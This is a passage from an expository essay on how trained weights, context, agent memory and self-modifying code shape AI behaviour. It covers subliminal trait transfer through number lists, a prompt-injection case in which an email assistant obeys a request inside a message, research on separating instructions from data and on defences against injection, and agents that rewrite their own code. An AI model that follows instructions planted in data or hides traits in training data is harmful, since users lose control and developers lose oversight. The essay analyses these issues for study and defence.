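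The effect is real but depends on how the student is trained. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a student on 25,800 number lists from a teacher instructed to love cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when training could change all of its weights, and 87% of the time when training could change only the smallest kind of adapter. They suggest that restricting training favours simple changes, and that a general liking for cats is a simpler change than thousands of small adjustments to number lists.

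Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the whole effect was a by-product of adapters, of which LoRA is the usual kind. They found it strongest in medium-sized adapters and absent in full fine-tuning, where training changes all the weights. But the best step size depends on the size of the adapter, and when Feng and colleagues tuned it separately for each size, the effect was strongest in the smallest adapter and weakened steadily as size increased. They also found that full fine-tuning transfers the trait with far more data, and Tang and colleagues found the same in a small model. The claim that the whole effect comes from adapters therefore looks wrong.

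Nief and colleagues' other finding, that the trait was in the weights but depended on context to appear, holds up better. Before training, one student model mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers. After training with the standard opening instruction of Qwen, a Chinese model, it mentioned them in 50% of its answers when the test used the same instruction and in 13% when the test used none.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether teacher and student need a shared start. When both came from the same small model, 97% of students became more likely to name the target animal than any student in a control group, and the typical increase among them was 35 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, 19% of students beat every control, and the typical increase was 0.8 percentage points. A shared start therefore isn't necessary, but with number lists it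 makes the effect much larger. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes this to the instruction pushing the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, part of which is specific to the model.

Part of the signal that carries the preference for an animal is simply how often the teacher chose each number. Tang and colleagues made artificial lists by drawing numbers at random, preserving only the frequency with which the teacher had used each one. These lists produced 40 to 92% of the original effect in the small Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in another family, OLMo.

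A developer can't filter this out by reading the training data, because the effect of the lists depends on the weights of the model being trained on them. The same file can pass on a love of owls to one model and have no effect on another. Checking the trained model may be easier. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that uses only the weights of a trained student, and it identified the hidden trait of nearly every student tested.

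### Editing weights with a program

Training is the usual way to set weights, but it isn't the only one. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *WeightCode*, had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, write ordinary programs that change another network's weights directly. Such a program reads the weights W and some information I about a new task, and calculates new weights:

W′ = p(W, I)

The language model examines the network, then writes up to eight candidate programs and receives a score for each. The researchers keep the best candidate that barely harms the network's existing abilities. The programs may measure the network's activity but may not use gradients to improve its answers. Afterwards, the edited network runs by itself with the same inference code as before.

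One test used SCAN, a set of tasks in which a network translates commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. The network had trained on "jump" by itself but never on "jump twice" or any other combination with "jump", and it got none of those combinations right. Claude received the grammar of the command language, 64 old commands and the one training example for "jump". It wrote a program that made two changes:

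- The network represents each word as a list of 128 numbers. The program set the list for "jump" to the average of the lists for "walk", "look" and "run", so that the network would combine "jump" with other words as it does those three.
- The program wrote 128 new weights and one constant into the output layer, so that the network would produce the jump action and not one of the other three.

These 257 changes raised accuracy on the new combinations from 0% to 99.8%. The first change alone did not raise accuracy, and the second alone raised it to 27%. For comparison, the researchers trained the network on examples generated from the grammar. This changed 152,718 weights and reached 99.6% accuracy. The examples included some of the test commands, so the comparison, if anything, favoured training.

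Changing 257 weights was enough because the network had already learned, through ordinary training, to combine verbs with words like "twice". The contrast with 152,718 is also less impressive than it looks, because ordinary training does nothing to keep the number of changed weights low. In a second SCAN test, which involved a new combination of known words, Claude's program changed 25,056 weights and reached 89.6%, while training on generated examples reached 100%. The experiment does show that a written rule can become part of a network's weights without first being turned into examples.

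### Why rerunning works and copying doesn't

Li and colleagues then tested whether an edit made for one small image-classifying network would help another. One of Claude's programs raised such a network's accuracy on noisy pictures by 33 percentage points. The program measured how noise shifted the network's internal signals, found units (small groups of weights that compute one signal) that did almost nothing on clean pictures, and rewrote them to detect the shift and subtract it.

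The researchers had five more networks with the same architecture, each trained from different random starting weights. When they ran the program on each of these, accuracy on noisy pictures rose by 28 to 31 points. When they instead added the first network's numerical changes to the others, accuracy didn't improve. The same was true of the other nine programs they tried.

Copying fails because the position of a weight has no fixed meaning. If an engineer swaps two units in the same layer, together with all their connections, the network still gives the same answers. Two networks that start from different random numbers can therefore learn the same task with their units in different places and with different strengths. A change to the tenth unit might fix a noise problem in one network and damage the recognition of cats in another. The program avoids this by looking for suitable units each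 time it runs. In one of the other networks, it put its corrections in the second, third and sixth blocks of layers, instead of the second, fourth and sixth as in the original.

Programmers have a similar problem with compiled software. A patch that overwrites byte 5,000 works only on an identical file, while a change to the source code still works after someone compiles the program for another processor.

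Copying weight changes does work between networks that started from the same weights. When Li and colleagues used larger networks with the same pretrained weights, the copied changes kept 87 to 96% of the benefit of rerunning the training. This is consistent with subliminal learning, where a teacher's number lists had far more effect on a student that shared its starting weights. In both cases, weights in corresponding positions have similar functions because the networks started out the same.

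### Whether a model contains what it learned from

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London reached opposite conclusions about whether a model's weights contain copies of its training data.

In the Munich case, GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for music authors, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics in training, but GEMA argued that they were now stored in the models' weights. OpenAI replied that its models hold statistical patterns, not texts, and that users' prompts produce the output. According to BananaIP's *When Chatbots Sing Songs AI Outputs and Copyright Liability*, OpenAI also pointed out that the weights are fixed after training and yield only probabilities, so the output depends on the prompt and on a partly random choice among likely tokens. This is an argument about binding time, since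 OpenAI places the creation of the text at the moment the user asks for it rather than at the end of training.

The court disagreed and largely ruled for GEMA on 11 November. As Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* explains, the judges relied on the fact that simply asking for the lyrics of a named song produced large parts of them almost word for word. GEMA didn't have to show where in the weights the lyrics were. The judges held that weights can be a copy even if they store the text only as probability values, according to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*, and that a legal exception for text and data mining covers temporary analysis but not lasting copies inside a model. They also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the output.

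This seems factually right for these songs. Morris and colleagues warn that output alone doesn't prove memorisation, because a suitable prompt can make a model produce almost any text. But a song title is only a few words long and the lyrics run to hundreds, so the title can't supply them. If we describe the lyrics in two parts, the weights and the prompt, nearly all the information is in the weights. Measurements can't determine whether such storage should legally count as copying.

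OpenAI has appealed. In April, Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reported its argument that the judges misunderstood how models work, because models don't store copies of training data that anyone can simply call up. Meanwhile, GEMA has won a second case in the same court, against the music generator Suno, which is also considering an appeal, according to Music Week's *GEMA wins court ruling on breach of copyright by AI music*. In that ruling, The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports, the judges compared the model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording, which still counts as a copy even though the format discards part of the original.

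The London case concerned Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's model for making pictures from text. Getty Images, a photo agency, argued that the model's weights embodied its photographs in a transformed form. Stability answered that nobody could reconstruct the photographs from the weights. On 4 November, the High Court held that an "infringing copy" must at some point have contained or stored a copy of the work, and that Stable Diffusion never had, according to Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP*. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

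The Freelance considers the Suno ruling a direct contradiction of the one in London. The rulings do conflict, but less than they appear to, because the judges had different evidence. In Munich, the model reproduced the lyrics on request. In London, Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the disputed pictures, and Getty had then dropped its complaint about them, as BananaIP's *Images Copyright and AI Getty Vs. Stable Diffusion* notes. That left the court to consider only the weights. Since a model can memorise one work and retain almost nothing of another, a single answer for a whole model will be wrong about some of its training data. Courts may also be able to avoid the question by looking only at output. An adviser to the EU's top court thinks Google may be liable for copyright infringement in what its Gemini chatbot writes, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot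 With EU Google Opinion*.

The face-search company Clearview AI relied on a different separation, between its algorithm and its database. In such a system, a trained network turns each photo of a face into a list of numbers, and a database stores the lists. To identify a stranger, the system converts a new photo and looks for the closest stored list. According to Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, when regulators accused Clearview of violating people's privacy, the company replied that its algorithm was neutral because it was separate from the database. Clearview could continue to operate in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in privacy law.

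Clearview was right about the engineering. An operator can delete one person's entry so that the search stops finding that person, without changing the network. But if the person's photos also helped train the network, deleting the entry doesn't remove the photos' effect on the weights. The neutrality claim is even weaker, because the network's purpose in this product is to search the database. Sun and colleagues see a similar gap in Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023. The regulator objected to the use of personal data in training, and OpenAI got the service restored by adding disclosures, although the model may still have contained the data.

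### What the weights can't show

Nobody can recover a full list of what went into a training run from the weights alone. Any set of correct receipts, whether one or a million, brings the till's weight to 1.2. A large network retains more clues about its training data, but Morris and colleagues' tests could hardly tell whether an average passage had been in a large training set. The architecture and task don't determine the weights either. Li and colleagues' image networks shared both, yet their weights were so different that edits to one couldn't be transferred to another. To reproduce a set of weights, a developer therefore needs the data, the training code, and a record of the random starting numbers and the order of the examples.

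Missing records can weaken a legal claim. Getty claimed that some of the copying for Stable Diffusion happened in the United Kingdom, but dropped the claim at the end of the trial. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* attributes this partly to Stability's limited record-keeping, which made it hard to establish what happened where. However, witnesses also testified that all the training took place on servers abroad.

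Records can also be wrong. Tang and colleagues needed small Pythia models that differed only in their random starting weights. A published collection was supposed to include several, but the team found that those models had not used different random seeds for their starting weights, so they had to train two new ones.

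## How models take instructions and learn while they run

Developers normally don't change a model's weights after training, so anything new reaches the model through its context. The same text there can serve as data, as examples to learn from, or as instructions. Suppose a clerk pastes ten receipts into a chatbot, each showing a price and a total that includes 20% tax. If the clerk asks for the sum of the totals, the receipts are data. If the clerk asks what to charge for an item priced at 80, without mentioning tax, the receipts are examples from which the model has to infer the tax rate. If one receipt has "round up to the nearest euro" printed at the bottom, the model may treat that line as an instruction, whether or not the clerk wanted it to.

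### Learning from examples in the context

Researchers use the term in-context learning for a model picking up a rule from examples in its context. The result resembles training on those examples, but the weights file stays the same, so the next user doesn't benefit.

Language models rely mainly on attention for this. For each token, an attention layer uses its stored weights to calculate three lists of numbers: a key, a value and a query. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, and the better a key matches, the more of its value goes into the output. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, set out a simplified version, linear attention, which keeps a table M and needs two steps per token:

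new M = old M + (key × value)

output = query × M

Suppose M starts at (0, 0) and the context produces two keys, (1, 0) and (0, 1), with values 3 and 5. The first pair adds (3, 0) to M and the second adds (0, 5), so M is now (3, 5). A query of (1, 0) picks out the first entry and returns 3. A query of (0, 1) returns 5, but it would have returned 0 before the second pair was added. The layer now computes a different function of its query, although no stored weight has changed.

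The layer could also keep the two pairs as a list and compare each query with each key, which gives 1 × 3 + 0 × 5 = 3. This always gives the same answer as the table. The context looks like data that the layer reads when it is kept as a list, but like weights that the layer applies once it is made into a table. Building the table is a small case of partial evaluation, since it fixes the context and leaves the query open. Ordinary attention uses a more complicated comparison that can't be reduced to a table of fixed size. Most language models therefore keep the whole list, and the work of comparing every token with every earlier one grows with the square of the text's length.

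Writing to the table is also a training step. M can be treated as a model with two weights, and the first pair as its training example. The prediction is 0 and the right answer is 3, so gradient descent with a step size of 1 adds 3 × (1, 0), as linear attention does. The two methods give different results when a key repeats. If a third pair has the key (1, 0) and the value 4, linear attention adds 4 to the stored 3 and stores 7. Gradient descent on the squared error adds only the difference between 4 and the current prediction of 3, so it stores 4. Some newer layers use this correction, called the delta rule. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) derives both kinds of layer as gradient descent on the context, with a different loss for each.

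The idea is older than language models. In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber designed pairs of networks in which a "slow" network learned by gradient descent to write the "fast" weights of another. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies a 1991 version as an early form of linear attention. Schmidhuber co-wrote that survey, so it isn't a neutral account of who came first, but the update rules of the 1991 version and linear attention do have the same form.

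In 2022, a team led by Johannes von Oswald showed that a linear attention layer with suitable stored weights carries out one step of gradient descent on the examples in its context. Small models trained on simple prediction problems ended up behaving in nearly the same way, so "training on the context" describes those models almost literally. The phrase fits a large chatbot given ten receipts more loosely, because the chatbot's attention isn't linear and its training covered more than fitting lines through points.

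### Layers that train during use

Later designers included a training step deliberately. In test-time training, a layer contains a small network, and gradient descent updates that network's weights as text comes in. Titans, a family of models from Google Research, uses such a network as a long-term memory alongside ordinary attention over recent text. For each new passage, the layer calculates the gradient of the memory's loss. A large gradient, which Behrouz and colleagues call surprise, means that the passage differs from what the memory holds, and it causes a large change to the memory. They add momentum, so that text just after a surprising passage also affects the memory, and a forgetting factor that shrinks old entries to make room.

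Most of a Titans model is fixed before anyone uses it, and only the memory's weights change during use. Ordinary training sets the weights that produce keys and values, and how the layer chooses its step size and forgetting factor for each input. It also sets a separate block of numbers that encodes knowledge about the task.

In one version of a test that hides an item in 16,000 tokens of other text, the best Titans model found the item 95% of the time, while three rival designs with compressed memories never did. The models were small, with at most 760 million weights. The results were hard for others to check because *Titans* came without code and left several design choices under-specified, as *Titans Revisited* (2025) found when it rebuilt the model from the description.

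*Nested Learning* goes further with a model called Hope. Part of Hope is a memory that produces the step size, forgetting rate and target values for its own updates, so the incoming text affects both what the memory stores and how it learns. Another part is a chain of blocks that update at different rates, so information overwritten in a fast block may survive in a slow one. In one experiment, models had to learn two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from material in the context. Ordinary in-context learning did much worse than it did with only one language. Hope with three extra levels of memory nearly matched the single-language results of ordinary in-context learning.

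Compressing the context makes it harder to look up an exact entry than keeping everything, as an ordinary transformer (the attention-based design behind most language models) does. In a test where models had to find particular items among several similar ones hidden in 16,000 tokens, the transformer scored 61% and Hope 15%, though Hope still beat the other models that relied on compressed memories. But Hope scored 100% on a test of tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones, where the transformer scored 46% on one set of strings and 0% on another.

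Behrouz and colleagues conclude that there is no clear line between training and use. They describe pre-training as in-context learning with the entire training set as the context. They are partly right mathematically, since the same kind of update can run in both phases. But they also say that what a model learns at test time disappears when the context does, because nothing transfers it to the more permanent weights. The practical difference is large, because a training step by the developer affects every later user, while an update to a temporary memory affects one conversation. One way to tell which kind of change has occurred is to check whether the new numbers are still there in the next session.

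Companies can't simply let every conversation update the permanent weights, because new training tends to overwrite old knowledge. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, describes this "catastrophic forgetting" as the main obstacle to models that keep learning. It also reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted someone would solve the problem satisfactorily in 2026. The work that followed Titans and Hope that year was more modest. *Decision Titan* (2026) applied Titans' memory to learning from recorded decisions. *VisionHOPE* (2026) put Hope's self-modifying part into image networks and found that its updates were unstable without a limit on their size. All the measurements here come from research models, not from a released chatbot that keeps changing its own weights.

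### No built-in mark for instructions

In-context learning is useful because text in the context can change what the model does, but this becomes a problem when the model is only supposed to process the text, not follow it. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an email assistant told to summarise messages and ignore any requests inside them. One message asked its human reader to confirm receipt by email, and the model sent the confirmation.

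An ordinary language model first looks up each token in a table to get a list of numbers, called an embedding. The word "send" gets the same embedding whether it comes from the user or from a stranger's email. Developers can put markers around the email, but the markers are also tokens, and the model has to learn what they mean during training.

Zverev and colleagues measured how much this matters. Let g(s, d) be the model's range of possible answers to the instructions s and the data d, and let x be an extra request, which they call a probe. The separation score is the average difference between

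g(s, x + d) and g(s + x, d)

that is, between the answers with the probe in the data and the answers with the probe in the instructions. If the model makes no distinction, the answers are the same and the score is zero.

Nobody can list all the possible answers, so the researchers used probes that can be checked by looking for a particular word in the output. In one test, the model had to judge whether a text about a product launch was positive or negative, and the probe asked what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appeared in the output, the model had answered the probe. The practical score is the share of probes that a model leaves unanswered when they are in the data, among those it answers when they are in the instructions.

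On 9,160 such tests, nine models scored between 13% and 73%. GPT-4 scored 21%, below its predecessor GPT-3.5. The researchers suspect that weaker models sometimes score better because they can't manage two tasks at once, so a high score isn't always a sign of good design. Choosing a better-worded prompt raised GPT-4's score to 95%, though that may be too high because GPT-4 had also helped to write the tests. Even with that prompt, it carried out hundreds of probes that it had been instructed only to process. Further training raised the average score for seven open models from 38% to 96%, but it also made them less useful. They answered only 50% of the probes they were supposed to answer, down from 68%. All nine models are now old, and current ones may score very differently.

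A theoretical argument suggests that better training can't close the gap completely. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start by asking how well anyone could guess where a piece of text came from by looking only at its numbers. If instructions and data are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − TV)

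where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sources produce identical patterns and 1 if they never overlap. Suppose a language has two words, and the first makes up 80% of instructions and 30% of data. TV is then 0.5, and the best guesser is wrong a quarter of the time. Real instructions and data share most of their vocabulary, so single words can't reveal their source reliably.

The argument is weaker for words in context, which carry more information. Pant and colleagues assume without proving that instructions and data still overlap after the model has processed the surrounding text. They also require a guarantee that two inputs with the same meaning will always lead to the same decisions about refusing, using tools or saving to memory. Training covers only some of the endless ways to write the same thing, so it can't certify the rest. This rules out a guarantee of perfect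 behavior from the model alone, but a company can't use it to work out whether its assistant will go wrong once in ten emails or once in ten million.

Anyone who can add text to a model's input may be able to influence what it does, which is a security risk. How much harm this can cause depends mostly on what the surrounding software lets the model do.

### Marking the data, or deciding outside the model

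One remedy is to mark which tokens are data. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) rotate the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, taking its numbers in pairs and turning each (a, b) into (−b, a). "Send" in an email then enters the model as a different list of numbers from "send" in an instruction. The rotation adds no weights. The software around the model decides what counts as data, so the author of an email can't switch the rotation off. The researchers fine-tuned models with the rotation on 51,800 ordinary tasks, with no examples of instructions placed in the data. They compared these with normal models that had the same training, plus markers and a prompt explaining which part was data.

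| Model | Separation, normal | Separation, rotated | Probes answered as instructions, normal | Probes answered as instructions, rotated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 81.0% | 38.8% | 39.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 80.9% | 60.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 64.1% | 71.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 71.4% | 58.9% | 66.3% |

Separation also rose in the other two models, by 44 percentage points in Mistral 7B. But Mistral then answered 25% of the probes it was supposed to answer, down from 45%, and Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell from 70% to 63%. The researchers attribute Mistral's drop to a brittle measure, since the model's score on a second test of usefulness rose slightly. An earlier method, which adds a learned list of numbers to each data embedding instead of rotating it, did not consistently improve separation.

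To check that the rotation itself was responsible, the researchers gave the misplaced probes ordinary instruction embeddings, and the model carried them out almost twice as often.

In Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier could tell rotated data tokens from instruction tokens with 100% accuracy at the first layer. Yet this model's separation score was 83%, so it still carried out about one in six of the probes that it could answer. The model had information about where the text came from but didn't always use it. A processor won't run code from a page of memory marked as non-executable, but a language model has no separate execution step for a mark to block. Every token feeds into the same calculation of the next one, and a mark is one more input to that calculation.

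The other remedy is to keep important decisions in ordinary code. Zverev and colleagues name two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, that work outside the model to control the flow of instructions and data. In the email assistant, for example, an ordinary program could fetch the day's messages, give each one to the model, collect the summaries and display them. The program has no step that sends anything, so a request inside a message can't cause a reply, however the model reacts to it. Pant and colleagues accept that their proof doesn't cover designs in which an external mechanism decides which tools to use. It also doesn't cover models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate networks, or that block attention from one to the other.

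Such a program protects the actions, but a misleading message can still produce a misleading summary. The approach also works best when someone can set the steps in advance. If the user says "do what Anna asks in her last email", the program has to treat Anna's text as an instruction and determine how far to follow it. A label attached when the email arrived could not have settled this, because the email's role depends on what the user wants later.

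### Notes that an agent saves for later

Many agents get around their fixed weights by writing things down. The scaffold lets the model save notes about a user, records of past work, or skill files, which are written procedures for recurring jobs. In a later session, the scaffold puts some of this text back into the context. Ren and colleagues count a change that an agent makes to its own memory as a form of self-improvement. (Agents can also edit the rest of their scaffold, including its code.)

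This adds another way to fix the shop's tax rate. Suppose an agent does the pricing, and on Monday it reads an email in which a supplier says the tax has gone up to 22%. It saves the note "Tax is 22%," and from Tuesday it charges 61 instead of 60 for an item priced at 50. Saving the note fixed the rate for every later sale, just as setting a constant in the source code would have, though no one edited the code or trained the model.

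The email was data when it arrived, but the note now works like an instruction. Unless the scaffold records where each note came from, the agent cannot tell on Tuesday that this one is based on what a supplier said rather than what the owner said. The agent may also save a note without the review that a change to the pricing code would get. Pant and colleagues include permission to write to memory among the decisions that need protecting, because a mistake there can affect later exchanges.

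Notes are easier to correct than weights. The owner can read the line, delete it and get the old prices back, unless the agent has copied the rate into other files. Ren and colleagues likewise describe changes to a scaffold as faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model, but less stable. The owner can also move notes to another model, which usually isn't possible with weight changes. The new model may interpret the notes differently, though, and a note is useless if the scaffold doesn't load it at the right moment.

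### Whether a growing memory changes the model

After a year, such an agent might have thousands of notes and behave very differently from when its owner installed it, while its weights file is still identical. The obvious description is that the agent has changed and the model hasn't. This fits the definitions of Sun and colleagues, in which a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and a system includes the model and other components, such as an interface. It also fits how companies run these products, since one copy of the weights can serve a million customers, each with different memories, and it would be odd to call that a million models. If the owner deletes the notes, the original behaviour comes back.

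The opposing argument is that the notes do change the model, because they can have the same effect as changing its weights. In linear attention, a pair of numbers in the context has the same effect as a change to a table of weights. More generally, by Kleene's theorem, any fixed input can be built into the program. A developer could fine-tune the model on the year's notes until it behaved in roughly the same way with an empty memory, and everyone would then agree that the model had changed. It seems arbitrary to say it hasn't changed when the same information is in a text file. A practical worry is that safety tests on the model with an empty memory may reveal little about how it behaves with a full one.

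The first view seems to be the better use of the word "model", because it picks out something engineers can check and copy. But it only identifies which part changed. Whether the old test results still apply depends on the whole agent, and for that question the second view is right.

Layers that train during use make even the first question harder. Suppose the shop's agent ran on a Titans-style model, and its operator saved the memory network's weights every evening instead of discarding them. The new tax rate would then be stored in those weights. On Sun and colleagues' definition, this looks like a change to the model, because gradient descent set those weights just as it set the model's other weights. Two shops could start charging 61 on the same morning because of the new tax rate, one through a change to its system and the other through a change to its model. In either case, an engineer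 trying to reproduce a wrong price from last Tuesday would need a copy of the memory as it stood that day.

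## Systems that rewrite their own code, training data and learning rules

An agent that saves notes can change its own behaviour for months while its weights and the code that loads the notes stay the same. Researchers have also designed systems that edit their own weights or code. Self-modification is a change that a system brings about in its own code, weights, learning rule or hardware. Most edits to a working program make it worse, so any self-modifying system needs an evaluator, which is a test, proof or score used to decide whether to keep a proposed change.

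### Rewriting only on proof

The design with the widest powers of self-modification exists only in theory. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that may rewrite any of its own software once it has proved that the rewrite will be useful.

The machine begins with two programs. One does its job, such as running a shop's till, and the other searches for proofs from axioms stored in the machine's software. The axioms describe the machine's initial code, what each hardware instruction does to the memory, how the surroundings may respond, and the machine's utility, usually its expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime. Storing a description of its own code isn't circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing itself.

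The proof searcher produces candidate rewrites, each with an attempted proof. It runs a rewrite as soon as it has proved that

u(switch now) > u(keep the current software)

where u is the utility. Suppose the till works out the tax by repeated addition, which takes 50 steps per sale, and a candidate rewrite uses a multiplication instruction that takes one. Installing it takes 1,000 steps. If the axioms say that a million sales are still to come and that faster sales earn more reward, switching saves almost 49 million steps, and the proof is mostly arithmetic.

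The right-hand side covers everything the machine might do if it waits, including finding a better rewrite later. A valid proof therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting, and Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal. But the guarantee depends on how accurate the axioms are. If they greatly overstate the number of sales, the machine may correctly derive that it should make a change that loses time.

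The machine can rewrite almost anything. It can replace or even delete its proof searcher, swap its axioms for theorems that follow from them, and change its utility function if the new one is provably better according to the old one. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with a 100-year life proving that it should spend ten of those years building faster hardware. But a rewrite can't alter the clock, the inputs or how the existing hardware executes each instruction.

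The Gödel machine's whole memory is one string of bits, and Schmidhuber calls some parts of it programs and others data only for convenience. There is therefore hardly any boundary between code and data. Both are firmly separated from the hardware, which turns one state of the memory into the next by a hardwired rule.

The design is impractical, mainly because the search for proofs is so large. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries out programs that write proofs, and it gives longer programs less time. If the language has 10 instructions, any particular program of 20 instructions gets one part in 10²⁰ of the search time. The machine could speed up its searcher, but only after the slow original has found the first proof. Kurt Gödel also proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine will miss some useful rewrites.

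Another problem is that nobody knows how to write axioms from which one could prove that a chatbot will write better software with a new search tool. Whether the tool helps depends on what the model learned in training, and a tool that suits one task may make the model perform worse on another.

### Testing instead of proving

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaced the proof with a test. Its system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model, a prompt and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The model's weights stay fixed, but the agent can edit the rest of itself because it is all Python code.

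In each round, a search process picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. The agent examines logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark, proposes one new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The search process tests the copy on 10 tasks, and on more if it does well. It adds the copy to the archive as long as the copy runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

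After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source software, up from 20.0%. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, are now old, so the gains matter more than the scores. The changes were mundane ones that let the agent view selected lines instead of whole files, replace a single passage of text, and have a model choose the best of several attempts at a task.

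Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions. In the first, the original agent made all the edits, and progress soon tapered off, which suggests that the edited agents had become better at editing. In the second, each agent built only on the latest version, and progress suffered because one bad edit held back everything after it. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents.

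The most useful result for separating code from weights came from running an evolved scaffold with models other than the one it had evolved around, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On SWE-bench, replacing the original scaffold with the evolved one raised the share of tasks solved from 19.0% to 59.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only from 23.0% to 33.0% for o3-mini. The improved code therefore worked with weights it had never run with, although the size of the gain depended heavily on the model. Changes to code like this are much more portable than changes to weights.

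The benchmark, the archive, the rule for picking parents and the weights all stayed fixed. The benchmark measured how well an agent could program, and because an agent edits itself by programming, a higher score also suggested that it was better at editing itself. This wouldn't work for an agent that writes poetry, because writing better poems wouldn't make it better at changing its code.

### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

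The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed, hand-written step to turn test results into instructions for the next edit. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this restriction in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent combines two agents in one editable program. The task agent does the job, and the meta agent edits both the task agent and itself.

In one experiment, the system had to improve at two jobs at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward formulas for training a simulated four-legged robot. During the run, the formulas had to make the robot walk forward, but in the final test they had a new goal, making it raise its body as high as possible. The table gives the median test scores from five runs of 100 rounds each, where higher is better.

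| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Existing human-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The starting agent scored 0.0 on paper decisions because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the improvement came from learning how to submit an answer. The hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant. The experiment shows that an editable meta agent can do the adapting that humans had done, but not that it does so better. On Polyglot, where the older system needed no adapting, the hyperagents' score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the older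 system's.

Zhang and colleagues then moved the evolved agents to a job they hadn't seen, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent and gave it 50 rounds to produce better task agents. The original meta agent's median score stayed at 0.0, while the evolved ones reached 0.630. An evolved meta agent paired with the original task agent reached 0.620, but an evolved task agent paired with the original meta agent reached 0.100. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from the meta agent, the code that makes edits.

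The hyperagents had written themselves a performance tracker and a memory for lessons from earlier rounds. One entry recorded that version 55 was the most accurate at judging papers but too harsh, and that version 64 had a better balance. A later entry recorded that the next change had overcorrected, so the agent now accepted 94% of papers.

The evolved meta agents seem to have an advantage mainly at the start. After 200 rounds of editing themselves, they reached 0.640 and the original agent reached 0.610, which is not a significant difference. Improvement through self-editing also doesn't have to accelerate. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives the example of a program that makes other programs faster and is then applied to itself. It might become 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second, and soon stop improving.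 Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the hyperagents' results don't establish accelerating improvement.

### Writing the training data

Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues describe SEAL in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). The system works in two loops and changes its weights but not its code.

In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes its own training examples from it. If the passage says that the sales tax has risen to 22%, the model might write "An item priced at 50 now costs 61." Ordinary training code then fine-tunes the model on these examples, and the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. In the outer loop, the researchers reward each set of examples according to how well the updated model answers, not how good the text looks. They keep the sets with the highest reward and train the model to write more like them.

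A model with about 7 billion weights answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the passage alone raised its score only to 33.5%. Adding examples the model wrote itself raised the score to 39.7%, and after two rounds of the outer loop the score was 47.0%. Using examples written by GPT-4.1, a much more capable model, gave 46.3%, so the smaller model had learned to write training data that worked at least as well for it as GPT-4.1's.

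In another test, a smaller model chose how to transform the examples in simple visual puzzles and picked training settings, such as the step size. Its success rate rose from 20% before the outer loop to 72.5% after it, but the set of puzzles was small and hand-picked. As the model repeatedly changed its weights to adapt to new passages, it got worse at answering questions about earlier ones.

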